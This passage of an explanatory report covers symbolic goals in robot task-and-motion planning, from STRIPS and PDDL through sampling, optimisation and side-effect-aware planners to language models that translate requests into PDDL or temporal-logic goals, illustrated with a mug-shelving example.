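# Symbolic goals in task-and-motion planning, and foundation models that write them

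## What is a symbolic goal in task-and-motion planning?

Task-and-motion planning (TAMP) is an area of robotics that deals with choosing a robot's sequence of actions together with the grasps, positions and paths needed to carry them out. A symbolic goal is the part of the planner's input that specifies what the robot should achieve. It is a logical formula, often a short list of statements such as "the mug is in the cupboard", and the robot succeeds when the final state of the world satisfies it. The planner has no other information about what anyone wants, so if the formula omits a requirement, later planning steps won't add it.

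For decades, experts wrote these formulas by hand in specialised planning languages. Today a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images, can write one from an ordinary request. This makes robots much easier to instruct. It also creates a new source of mistakes, because the model may write the wrong formula and the person who made the request may never see it.

A robot is at a kitchen table with a mug of coffee, a plate and a glass on it. It can also reach a cupboard, a sink and the floor. The plate is so close to the mug that the gripper cannot fit around the mug. Somebody says "put the mug away", and the robot receives the goal `(in mug cupboard)`.

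### Why a robot needs both a plan and a path

A plan with only two actions, picking up the mug and placing it in the cupboard, fails because the plate leaves no collision-free way to grasp the mug. The robot has to move the plate first and put it somewhere, preferably not in front of the cupboard door. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, a survey of the field. The goal is to have a pot on a stove burner, but a kettle is already there, so the plan needs an extra action. They conclude that methods which handle the actions and the geometry separately cannot solve such problems in general.

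Planning the whole job as one long motion does not work either. Ordinary motion planning searches for a path through the robot's configuration space, which has one dimension for each joint the robot controls. An arm with seven joints has a seven-dimensional space and can move in any direction within it, unless an obstacle is in the way. The mug, the plate and the glass add eighteen more dimensions, since each needs six numbers for its position and orientation. The robot cannot control these directly. The mug moves only when the robot touches it, and once it is in the gripper, its motion depends on the grasp.

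Garrett and colleagues describe TAMP as a hybrid search. Some choices are discrete, such as which object to pick up next. Others take real values, such as the exact grasp or resting position, and the robot needs continuous paths between them. In *Task and Motion Informed Trees*, Thomason, Strub and Gammell (2022) describe TAMP as deciding what to do and how to do it, and they note that either decision can change which options remain later in the plan.

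A symbolic goal describes what the robot should achieve, not how it should move. Agostini and Piater (2023), in *Unified Task and Motion Planning using Object-centric Abstractions of Motion Constraints*, argue that symbolic descriptions are ambiguous and leave the physical constraints on a task underdetermined. This makes the motion planner's job harder, but it is mostly convenient for the person giving the order, since hardly anyone who wants a mug put away wants to specify its coordinates on the shelf.

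### Predicates, literals, states and actions

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. The predicate `in` has two places, one for a thing and one for its container. A literal is a predicate with particular objects in its places, such as `(in mug cupboard)`, or the negation of one, such as `(not (in mug cupboard))`. Other authors use "ground predicate", "proposition" or "symbol" for much the same thing.

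The order of the names inside the brackets is a convention that varies between papers. For a cup standing on a table, Agostini and Piater write `on cup table`, while *Leveraging Inter-object Affordances for Efficient Planning in Contact-rich Tasks* (2026) uses `on table cup`. A reader who knows only one convention will read the other backwards, and needs the predicate's definition to know which object is on top.

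A symbolic state is the collection of literals that are true at one moment. Even small vocabularies produce many states. Garrett and colleagues describe a kitchen with one robot, one pizza and one book using five variables: the locations of the robot, the pizza and the book, what the robot is holding, and whether the pizza has been cooked. These variables have 19 possible values in total, which combine into 600 states. The number of states generally grows exponentially as variables are added.

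Each symbolic state also covers a continuous range of physical states. The mug can stand at the front or back of the shelf, with its handle pointing either way, and the literal `(in mug cupboard)` stays the same. *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) defines the set of goal states to include every continuous state consistent with the symbolic goal. A program still has to determine which positions count as "in", which is a separate source of error.

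Actions connect one state to the next. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which list what changes afterwards. A simple version of picking something up looks like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?x ?s)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?s) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on ?x ?s))
               (not (hand-empty))))
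```

The names with question marks are placeholders. If `?x` is `mug` and `?s` is `table`, the action requires the mug to be on the table and the hand to be empty. Afterwards, the robot holds the mug, the mug is no longer on the table, and the hand is no longer empty. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same, so the plate and the glass do not move.

This action doesn't represent the plate being in the way. A TAMP system adds constraints on the continuous quantities: the grasp must be stable, the arm must be able to reach it, and the path must be free of collisions. These constraints account for the plate, so the person who writes the goal can ignore it.

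### STRIPS and PDDL

The notation goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built for the institute's robot research. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), *STRIPS*, a technical note written while the program was still being built, explains the choice of notation. A matrix or a list can hold the whole state of a puzzle or board game, but a robot needs many facts about where things are, what they are like, and where the open spaces and boundaries lie. Fikes and Nilsson chose to represent those facts as sentences of first-order logic, mainly, they wrote, because programs for finding proofs in that logic already existed.

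Their example of a goal is "push a box to place b", which they wrote as $(\exists u)(\mathrm{BOX}(u) \wedge \mathrm{AT}(u,b))$, meaning that some thing $u$ is a box and is at b. Any box will do. The formula leaves out the pushing and describes only the outcome, so a box that was already at b satisfies it without the robot moving.

The journal article, *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), followed a year later and translated "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" into $\mathrm{AT}(B,a) \wedge \mathrm{AT}(C,a)$. It described each action by a precondition, a list of formulas to delete from the description of the world, and a list of formulas to add. To push object k from m to n, for instance, the robot and the object must both be at m. The program deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged,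 including the fact that boxes stay put when the robot walks past them. With the two lists, any fact that the action's description omits carries over.

Fikes and Nilsson also warned readers not to confuse an operator, which changes a description during planning, with the routine that drives the robot. TAMP exists in large part because a planner can apply an operator even when the robot can't carry out the corresponding routine, as when a plate blocks the mug.

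The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) was created for the 1998 AIPS planning contest, whose organisers, chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale, wanted to compare planners on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote the language's manual, *PDDL*. A list of *PDDL papers* from ICAPS, the planning community's main conference, gives this manual as the original definition. According to the same list, the next contest, in 2000, used a smaller version that dropped many features that had gone unused.

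A PDDL task has two parts. The domain file defines the predicates and the actions, what the manual calls the "physics" of the domain. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The manual's own example concerns a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck. All three start at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase, and the owner wants the briefcase and the dictionary at work but the paycheck left at home. The goal clause is:

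```
(:goal (and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home)))
```

The keyword `:goal` marks the clause as the condition the final state must meet. `and` requires every literal after it to be true. The predicate `at` relates an object to a location. The objects `B`, `D` and `P` are the briefcase, dictionary and paycheck, and the locations are `office` and `home`. PDDL also allows "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all" in a goal, if the planner supports them.

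The last literal in that clause does a lot of work. In this domain, moving the briefcase moves everything inside it, so the planner can only satisfy `(at P home)` by taking the paycheck out first. Delete the literal and the shortest plan has two steps: put the dictionary in the briefcase, and carry the briefcase to the office, paycheck included. The shortened goal is perfectly good PDDL. (The example does contain a formal slip. Ghallab and colleagues declare `in` with two places and then use it with one, as `(in P)`. A syntax checker can flag that kind of mistake. It has no grounds to object to the missing paycheck.)

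The form has hardly changed since. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that receives camera images and the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". A vision-language model writes the goal, which is for one packet to be on the right tray and the other on the left. Like the 1971 goal for boxes B and C, it is two `On` literals joined by "and". A soda can blocks the grasp of one packet, and the planner can add steps to move it. Having a model write the goal is new, but closely integrated TAMP systems still rely almost universally on human experts to write the actions, according to *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026).

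### The coffee in the mug

For the kitchen table, a problem file might read:

```
(define (problem put-mug-away)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects mug plate glass table cupboard sink floor)
  (:init (on mug table) (on plate table) (on glass table)
         (hand-empty))
  (:goal (in mug cupboard)))
```

PDDL normally treats any literal missing from `:init` as false, so the mug does not start in the cupboard, but a literal missing from `:goal` may be true or false in the final state. Suppose that each of the three objects ends up in one of the four places and that nothing is stacked. Of the 64 possible arrangements, 16 have the mug in the cupboard, and all 16 satisfy the goal, including the seven with the plate, the glass or both on the floor.

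Nothing in the file represents the coffee. The person who said "put the mug away" also wanted the mug emptied, but probably thought that was obvious. The robot moves the plate aside, lifts the mug and shelves it with the coffee still inside. The final state satisfies the goal, so the task is complete by the planner's test.

This is a misspecification: a difference between the goal the robot is given and what the person wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, offer a formal definition for symbolic goals. Let $G^H$ be the stated goal, $G^*$ the goal the person really has, and $\mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D)$ the state that results from carrying out the plan $\pi$ from initial state $I$ in domain $D$. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan exists for which

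$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I, D) \not\supseteq G^*.$$

In words, the robot could do everything the goal requires and still not give the person what they wanted. Here $G^H$ contains only `(in mug cupboard)`, while $G^*$ also contains something like `(empty mug)`, so the plan that shelves the full mug satisfies $G^H$ but not $G^*$. Whether the definition applies depends on the circumstances as well as the goal's wording. If the mug had been empty from the start and the robot had no way to fill it, the same one-literal goal would have been sufficient.

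Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a household robot that makes tea from the nearest leaves, poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard, when the user had hoped for good ones. They attribute such gaps between what people specify and what they want partly to forgetfulness and partly to people's beliefs about the task. For example, people don't specify that tea should contain water because they don't imagine tea without it.

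Their definition is narrower than the everyday sense of a wrong goal. It covers goals that omit a requirement or name the wrong object, since a robot told to shelve the glass could do so and leave the mug on the table. It excludes goals with unwanted extra requirements. If the formula also required the glass to be in the cupboard, any plan that satisfied it and left the mug empty would still satisfy the person's own goal. In this report, "misspecification" includes such goals too.

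A plate left on the floor is what safety researchers call a side effect, a change that nobody requested and the goal does not forbid. Most work on side effects concerns Markov decision processes, often with reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward replaces the goal formula. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that underspecified objectives may become an important problem for symbolic planners too.

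Robots can also receive goals that aren't formulas. A goal image is a picture of the desired final scene. A latent goal is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent the desired outcome. The network often computes this vector from a goal image, and the planner then looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it, as Hara and Suzuki explain in *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026). In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the vector has 327,680 entries.

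Any of these forms of goal can contain the mistake about the coffee. `(in mug cupboard)` is short enough to read at a glance, but nothing in it shows that a literal is missing. A photograph of a mug on a shelf might show the coffee if it were taken from above. Which form of goal lets a person notice that it is wrong and then correct it?

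## How does a planner turn a symbolic goal into robot motion?

The goal `(in mug cupboard)` doesn't specify the positions or joint angles a robot arm needs to move. Many planners first search for a sequence of symbolic actions that would make the goal true, then sample these values for each action. If sampling fails, they search for another sequence. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, describes task-and-motion planning similarly. The planner determines everything the goal leaves unspecified, including what happens to the plate.

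### Putting the mug away, step by step

The search begins with the symbolic facts alone. The mug is on the table and the hand is empty, so two actions are enough: pick up the mug and place it in the cupboard. With the arm's movements included, the plan looks like this:

```
move   from q0 to q1 along path1
pick   mug at pose p0 with grasp g
move   from q1 to q2 along path2, holding the mug
place  mug at pose p1 with grasp g
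```

The planner already has `q0`, the arm's current configuration, and `p0`, the mug's current position and orientation. The other values are blanks, and in their survey, Garrett and colleagues call a plan with such blanks a plan skeleton. The blanks depend on one another. For example, `pick` and `place` both use the grasp `g`, so a grasp that works at the table is useless if it makes the hand collide with the shelf.

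Next the planner fills in the blanks by sampling. It picks a grasp with one finger on each side of the mug and a resting pose on the cupboard shelf. An inverse-kinematics solver, which computes joint angles from a desired hand position, supplies `q1` and `q2`. A motion planner then looks for the first path, but a collision checker finds that the fingers would hit the plate.

One failed grasp is little evidence that the skeleton won't work, so the planner backtracks. *Learning to Correct Mistakes* (2022) describes this stage as a search through a tree, with one level for each step of the skeleton and several sampled values at each level. When a value violates a constraint and the search hits a dead end, it returns to the level above and tries another value there. For the mug, the planner tries turning the hand, approaching from the other side and gripping lower down, but the plate is in the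 way each time.

The planner can't conclude from this that no grasp exists. Garrett and colleagues point out that sampling methods can fail to find a solution in the time available, but they never prove that there is none. At some point the planner has to abandon the skeleton without proof that it is infeasible and try another. Shakey, the early robot that used STRIPS, planned a sequence of abstract actions, such as which rooms to visit, but could not look for a different sequence if the motions turned out to be impossible.

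A planner that receives only the message "this skeleton failed" might now waste time moving the glass. The program in *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, by Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, also gives the planner the reason for the failure. It takes one of the failed attempts, identifies which object the robot would have hit, and adds that as a symbolic fact, which in the kitchen would be `(obstructs plate mug)`. The task planner runs again with this fact. Picking up the mug now requires that nothing obstructs it, so the new skeleton has four manipulation steps: pick the plate, place the plate, pick the mug, place the mug. The planner samples a grasp and a new resting pose for the plate, finds a path, and then finds a grasp on the mug now that the space beside it is clear.

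Sometimes the robot can't move the reported obstruction. If it tried to grasp the mug from below, for example, the reported fact might be that the table obstructs the mug, and no symbolic plan can fix that. Srivastava and colleagues' program then goes through other failed attempts until it finds one whose obstruction the task planner can deal with.

There are too many possible obstructions to work out all of them in advance. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a flat world with five objects and ten sample points along each axis needs close to 50,000 "obstructs" facts for the initial state alone. For one arm and the base of a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, they put the number at about $10^{11}$.

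### PDDLStream and logic-geometric programming

In the procedure above, the task planner has no description of the samplers and gets geometric information only when something fails. *PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) extends PDDL to include the samplers in the planning problem. A stream is a program that generates values, together with a declaration of the facts those values will satisfy. For instance, the inverse-kinematics stream takes an object, a pose and a grasp, returns an arm configuration, and declares that this configuration puts the hand where that grasp and pose require. The code inside the stream can be anything, since the planner relies only on the declaration.

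The planner can therefore plan with values that do not exist yet. It gives each stream's output a placeholder, which Garrett and colleagues call an optimistic object, and passes the problem to an ordinary PDDL planner as though every stream would succeed. It then runs only the streams that the resulting plan needs. In their worked example of moving one block to a region, the planner creates 13 possible stream calls and the plan it finds uses six: one for the grasp, one for the new pose, two for arm configurations and two for paths. If a call returns nothing, the algorithm postpones that combination and searches for a plan that doesn't depend on it.

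One of their test problems resembles the kitchen scene. The robot has to put either of two blue blocks on a green region, and a red block stands in front of the nearer one. The first optimistic plan always fails because the red block obstructs every way of picking up that blue block, but a plan that moves the red block first works with many different sampled values. The simplest of the four algorithms they tested, which runs every stream it can before planning, solved only 83% of these problems within the two-minute limit. Their best algorithm splits its time equally between looking for new plans and sampling more values for plans it already has.

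Logic-geometric programming, which Marc Toussaint introduced in 2015, replaces sampling with optimisation. The unknowns are the whole motion $x(t)$ and the sequence of symbolic states $s_1, \dots, s_K$. Following the account in *Deep Visual Reasoning* (2020), and leaving out some terms, the problem is

$$\min_{x,\,s_{1:K}} \int c\big(x(t), s_{k(t)}\big)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_{eq} = 0,\;\; h_{ineq} \le 0,\;\; s_K \in S_{goal}(g).$$

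Here $c$ is a cost, such as effort, and $k(t)$ is the phase of the plan at time $t$. The functions $h_{eq}$ and $h_{ineq}$ express the physical constraints, which change with the symbolic state. For example, while the robot holds the mug, the mug has to move with the hand. The last condition is the symbolic goal $g$. The solver searches a tree of symbolic states, each with its own trajectory optimisation problem. It has a solution when it reaches a goal state whose optimisation problem is feasible.

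For the skeleton that goes straight to the mug, the optimiser adjusts the grasp, the path and the shelf position together and still can't avoid the plate. For the skeleton that moves the plate first, the optimiser must also find the plate's new position. *Object-Centric Task and Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2019) lists as an advantage that the method considers all the geometric values at once, so it never has to backtrack because of an unlucky early choice. But according to Garrett and colleagues' survey, such optimisers find only a local optimum, which may violate the constraints even when a solution exists elsewhere.

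The solver still needs a way to choose which skeletons to test. *A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving* (Ortiz-Haro, Karpas and colleagues, 2022) uses a PDDL planner to propose a sequence and a nonlinear solver to test it. When the test fails, the method extracts a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. In the kitchen, the conflict would be grasping the mug while the plate is in its original position. The method then rewrites the symbolic problem to forbid every plan that contains this conflict, including all those that start by moving the glass.

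### Working backwards from the goal

Goal regression begins at the other end. It takes the goal and an action that could come last, and computes what must have been true just before. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, credit Waldinger with introducing the operation in 1975. For a set of required facts $\varphi$ and an action $a$, they define it as

$$R(\varphi, a) = \big(\varphi \setminus \mathrm{Add}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{Pre}(a), \quad \text{provided } \mathrm{Del}(a) \cap \varphi = \emptyset.$$

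The planner removes the requirements that the action achieves and adds the action's preconditions. It can't use an action that would delete something still required.

Suppose that picking something up requires it to be reachable. At first this holds for the plate but not for the mug, and setting the plate down elsewhere makes the mug reachable. Regression then gives the following requirements:

```
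at the end                     (in mug cupboard)
before placing the mug         (holding mug)
before picking up the mug      (on mug table) (hand-empty) (reachable mug)
before setting down the plate  (on mug table) (holding plate)
before picking up the plate    (on mug table) (on plate table)
                               (hand-empty) (reachable plate)
```

Every fact in the last line is already true in the kitchen, so the planner can read the plan from bottom to top and carry it out. The glass and the coffee never appear because nothing in the goal depends on them. The plan also doesn't specify where the robot sets down the plate, except that the spot must be clear of the mug.

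Robot planners have to combine this with geometry. *FFRob* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2016) describes a planner by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that regresses the goal symbolically and uses quick, approximate motion planning to choose poses and paths as it goes. Its advantage is that the goal strongly influences which actions the planner considers. *FFRob* also describes a planner by Stilman and Kuffner for robots that must reach a place through movable clutter. It too works backwards, computing the space the robot will sweep through and marking any object in that space for removal. Removing an object sweeps through more space, which may contain more objects, so the planner repeats the check. The method is for problems in which the robot needs to move each object at most once.

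### Sixteen acceptable endings

Whichever method it uses, the planner may stop at any of the 16 arrangements, out of 64, that have the mug in the cupboard. In seven of those, the plate, the glass or both are on the floor. If the domain also had a predicate for whether the mug is empty, each arrangement would come in two versions, so the goal would accept 32 states, and in half of them the mug would still have coffee in it.

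The worked example in Srivastava and colleagues contains a harmless case of the same thing. The goal is for block b1 to end up in a region called S, but block b2 is in the way. The revised plan puts b2 in S as well. The goal neither requires nor forbids this because it doesn't mention b2, and the example assumes that an object in S no longer blocks anything.

Most planners can choose among acceptable endings, usually by preferring a short plan. In the kitchen, the robot has to move the plate and the mug, which takes two picks and two places. Moving the glass is unnecessary and would add two more actions, so the shortest plans leave it on the table. That cuts the 16 arrangements to four: the plate elsewhere on the table, in the cupboard, in the sink or on the floor. All four take the same number of actions, so the choice among them may depend on the order in which the planner tries the surfaces,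 or on chance. In PDDLStream's example domain, the stream that proposes resting places draws them at random.

Action costs can break the tie. If the cost is the distance the hand travels, the plate goes to the nearest clear surface, which might well be the floor if the table is crowded. The choice of cost can also change which blocks the robot moves. In the problem with the red and blue blocks, the plan with the fewest actions fetches the distant blue block and leaves the red one in place, while the plan with the least travel moves the red block and takes the nearer blue one. Both plans satisfy the goal but leave the room in different states.

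A designer could instead penalize the robot for disturbing things. Klassen and colleagues do this by turning the avoidance of side effects into an ordinary problem of minimizing a total penalty. Once the robot has reached its goal, the planner must check off every fact that the goal leaves out. Checking off a fact adds 1 to the penalty if the fact has changed and 0 otherwise, so the plan with the lowest penalty changes the fewest of these facts.

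In the kitchen, this method would sensibly favor keeping the plate on the table. Moving the plate to another part of the table changes no symbolic fact about it, since `(on plate table)` is true before and after, while putting it on the floor changes two. However, the method would make the robot *less* likely to empty a full mug when the goal doesn't require it, because leaving the mug full changes nothing and pouring the coffee away adds to the cost.

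Counting changes is also a rough measure of harm. In one of Klassen and colleagues' test problems, the standard plan caused six side effects but left every goal on a list of other agents' possible goals achievable. The plan with the fewest side effects caused two but made one of those goals unachievable. When they instead chose plans by how many of the listed goals would remain achievable, every goal stayed achievable. All the side-effect methods took at least ten times as long as standard planning. None can protect a fact that the domain has no predicate for, such as whether a vase is broken.

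### Goals that exclude the floor

The direct remedy is to write a better goal. PDDL has several ways of doing so. Negation can forbid a particular outcome: adding `(not (on plate floor))` reduces the 16 arrangements to 12, three of which still have the glass on the floor. A universal quantifier covers every dish at once and leaves only the nine good ones:

```
(:goal (and (in mug cupboard)
            (empty mug)
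            (forall (?x - dish) (not (on ?x floor)))))
```

Here `?x - dish` restricts the condition to objects that the problem file lists as dishes. If the file doesn't list the glass as a dish, the condition doesn't apply to it. Quantifiers can also loosen a goal by replacing a named object with "there exists". If all three objects are dishes, `(exists (?x - dish) (in ?x cupboard))` accepts 37 of the 64 arrangements, including those in which the robot puts away the glass and leaves the mug where it was.

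Later versions of PDDL allow numeric conditions, so the goal could require `(= (coffee-ml mug) 0)` instead of `(empty mug)`. Either condition is useful only if the domain has an action that empties the mug. Numeric conditions also make planning harder. Garrett and colleagues note in their survey that numeric planners can't directly handle most TAMP problems, because these planners assume a finite set of actions.

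All of these conditions apply only to the final state. A robot could satisfy the goal above by putting the plate on the floor, shelving the mug, and returning the plate to the table, even though the plate might then be dirty. It could also empty the mug by spilling its contents.

PDDL3, the language of the 2006 planning competition, can express conditions on the whole plan. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, wanted a way to deal with problems that have a large set of solutions, or goals that a robot can't achieve all together. The website of the fifth International Planning Competition gives the two main additions as state trajectory constraints, which restrict the states a plan passes through, and soft goals, which a valid plan need not achieve. A trajectory constraint for the kitchen might be:

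```
(:constraints (always (not (spilled coffee))))
```

The operator `always` requires a condition to hold in every state. Other operators express order. For example, `(sometime-before (in mug cupboard) (empty mug))` requires the mug to have been empty at some point before it goes into the cupboard.

A soft goal, or preference, has a name, and the problem file sets the penalty added to the plan's cost if it is violated. An example on Planning.wiki, a reference site for the language, sets a penalty of 10 for failing to visit London before Glasgow and 5 if the lorry doesn't end at its depot. In the kitchen, a preference called `off-floor` with a penalty of 10 would lead the planner to choose the table or the sink for the plate whenever that adds less than 10 to the rest of the plan's cost. If every other surface were full, the robot could still use the floor and finish the job, whereas a hard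 constraint would leave it with no plan.

| Condition added to `(in mug cupboard)` | Plate or glass left on the floor | Coffee left in the mug | Coffee spilled on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(forall (?x - dish) (not (on ?x floor)))` in the goal | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| `(empty mug)` or `(= (coffee-ml mug) 0)` in the goal | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
| `(not (spilled coffee))` in the goal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the robot wipes it up |
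| `(always (not (spilled coffee)))` as a constraint | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| `off-floor` as a preference | Discouraged | Allowed | Allowed |

No single condition covers all three problems, and each condition depends on a predicate that someone has defined. The *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues allows constraints in the domain file as well as in the problem file, so a household could state once that dishes never go on the floor and have the rule apply to every request. A person who checked only the goal would not see this rule.

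Trajectory constraints make the search harder because a robot can make a violation inevitable long before it happens. Suppose the robot must never put anything on the floor, and the table, sink and cupboard are full. If it moves a plate and puts something else in the plate's spot, the only place left for the plate is the floor. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simple case of a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. The paper's planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, this and the paper's related techniques often did better than discarding states only once the condition had become true.

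### Aims that come in degrees

Some aims are a matter of degree and don't divide states into acceptable and unacceptable ones, such as putting a mug as far back on the shelf as it will go or placing plates close together. In *Optimal Constrained Task Planning as Mixed Integer Programming*, Adu-Bredu, Devraj and Jenkins (2022) object that TAMP planners which require symbolic goals can't plan for aims that "can only be evaluated by an objective function". They consider it a chore for an expert to have to invent a symbol for the continuous aim.

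Their alternative puts the symbols and the numbers into one optimisation problem. A variable $p_{f,t}$ is 1 if fact $f$ holds at time $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $q_{a,t}$ is 1 if the robot takes action $a$ at that time. Ordinary inequalities can then express the logic of planning:

$$q_{a,t} \le p_{f,t} \;\text{ if } f \text{ is a precondition of } a, \qquad p_{f,t+1} \le \sum_{a \in \mathrm{add}_f} q_{a,t}, \qquad p_{f,T+1} = 1 \;\text{ for } f \in G.$$

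The first inequality prevents an action from occurring unless its preconditions hold, and the second requires some action to account for each fact. A "no-op" action carries over a fact that stays the same. The equation requires the goal facts to hold at the end. The solver minimises a function $J$ of the continuous variables, such as the total distance the robot travels, subject to these and to geometric constraints. The method keeps the symbolic goals in $G$ and adds a continuous target and an objective.

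The solver guarantees the best plan only if $J$ is convex, roughly a function with a single valley. The total distance travelled is convex, but an objective like "put the two mugs as far apart as possible" is not. The approach also slows down as problems grow. On purely symbolic block-stacking tasks with four blocks, it took about 0.04 seconds, while Fast Downward, a standard symbolic planner, took 0.10. With nine blocks, it took 0.72 seconds and Fast Downward took 0.22. In five simulated warehouse tasks, building the graph of possible plans took between 5 and 87 seconds, although solving the resulting program took less than one second.

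Other TAMP planners could already do part of this. PDDLStream lets a designer attach a cost function to an action, so placing the mug could have a higher cost the further it stands from the back of the shelf. The planner adds up these costs action by action, which suits the depth of one mug better than the even spacing of six plates. Logic-geometric programming has a built-in objective, and *Object-Centric Task and Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* gives minimising the robot's energy use and maximising the height of a stack of blocks as examples. A designer can also turn the aim into a constraint, for instance that the mug must stand within five centimetres of the back wall, but the robot then stops at five centimetres even if it could have reached one. In some recent systems, a vision-language model writes such constraints.

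The objection is therefore right about the goal formula but much weaker against the planner as a whole. However, the cost function is usually written in the domain file or in program code, where the person who asked for the mug is unlikely to look. Two robots with the same goal, `(in mug cupboard)`, can leave the plate in different places, one in the sink and the other on the floor, because their designers chose different costs.

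## How do foundation models turn a request into a symbolic goal?

In most systems of this kind, the foundation model translates the request and some description of the scene into either a goal clause or a whole problem file. An ordinary planner then works out the actions. If the request is "put the mug away", the model has to interpret the phrase, but it can leave the planner to work out that the plate is in the way of the mug.

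### Why the model translates and the planner plans

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) divided the work this way because the language models of the time translated well but planned badly. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to rearrange a stack of five blocks, with at most one block directly on top of any other. Its plan broke this rule by putting block b3 on b5 and, two steps later, b2 on b5 as well.

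In LLM+P, GPT-4 writes a PDDL problem file from an English description of the situation and the goal. Fast Downward finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English. An expert has to supply the domain file, plus one sample description with its matching problem file. On 20 block-stacking problems, this system found an optimal plan for 90%. GPT-4 planning alone found an optimal plan for at most 20% and a correct plan, optimal or not, for at most 30%.

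Without the sample file, LLM+P solved no problems in any of the seven test domains. GPT-4's file for the five blocks looked like proper PDDL, but it used an invented predicate, `(empty)`, and omitted that b1 was on the table. Even with a sample, LLM+P solved no problems in a domain where robots paint floor tiles. Liu and colleagues attribute most failures to faulty problem files, such as ones that don't record which tiles are connected.

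They also tried the system on a home robot, which had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 wrote this goal:

```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry) (at soup-can recycle-bin)))
```

The planner had the robot carry the bottle while dealing with the can, at a total cost of 22. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and then came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

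He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, note that language models now often do well when they plan directly from text, even in complex domains. This weakens the original case for the split. But a symbolic goal is useful even when a model plans well. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, point out that PDDL goals are interpretable and that a program can check them before planning starts.

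### Writing only the goal clause

The simplest design asks the model for a goal and nothing else. Someone else, or some other program, supplies the predicates, the actions, the objects and the initial state. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a PDDL description of the domain, some sample translations and an English request. For the kitchen, a cut-down prompt of this type might be:

```
Predicates: (in ?x ?y) (on ?x ?y) (empty ?x) (holding ?x) (hand-empty)
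Objects:    mug plate glass table cupboard sink floor
Sample:     "Put the glass in the sink" becomes (:goal (in glass sink))
Request:    "Put the mug away"
Write one PDDL goal for the request.
```

A model would probably answer `(:goal (in mug cupboard))`. It might instead answer `(:goal (and (in mug cupboard) (empty mug)))`, since people seldom store mugs with coffee in them. Both are valid PDDL, and the request doesn't show which one the person meant.

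Xie and colleagues split the translation into understanding the domain, inferring the goal and writing it in PDDL. In the mug example, the model has to work out which name comes first after `in`, what "away" means, and where the brackets go. A syntax checker can't catch a wrong guess about "away", because `(in mug sink)` is also valid PDDL.

GPT-3.5 could often fill in what a request left out. For "Set a table for two", it wrote a goal with two cups, plates and utensils. It did badly when it had to count or reason about space, as in "Put the pen into the box that has three books". The correct goal for that request is a single literal, something like `(in pen box2)`, but checking it requires knowing what is in `box2`.

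Researchers still use the goal-only design. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally, and every model got more than 92% right. This design gives the reader the least to check, but the reader has to trust that the rest of the problem file is correct. In the kitchen example, the goal is one clause with one or two literals, though a goal for a laid table could have a dozen.

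### Temporal logic and a loop of checks

Some requests specify timing and order as well as the final state. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 and GPT-4 to translate such requests into signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula combines predicates with "and", "or" and "not", as PDDL does, and adds three operators with time limits. $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means that a condition holds at some point between times $a$ and $b$, $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$ that it holds throughout, and $\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}$ that one condition holds until another becomes true.

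Suppose the person says "put the mug away within two minutes, empty it first, and keep the plate off the floor". With times in seconds, a translation could be:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,120]}\,\mathrm{in}(m,c)\;\wedge\;\big(\neg\,\mathrm{in}(m,c)\;\mathbf{U}_{[0,120]}\;\mathrm{empty}(m)\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,120]}\,\neg\,\mathrm{on}(p,f)$$

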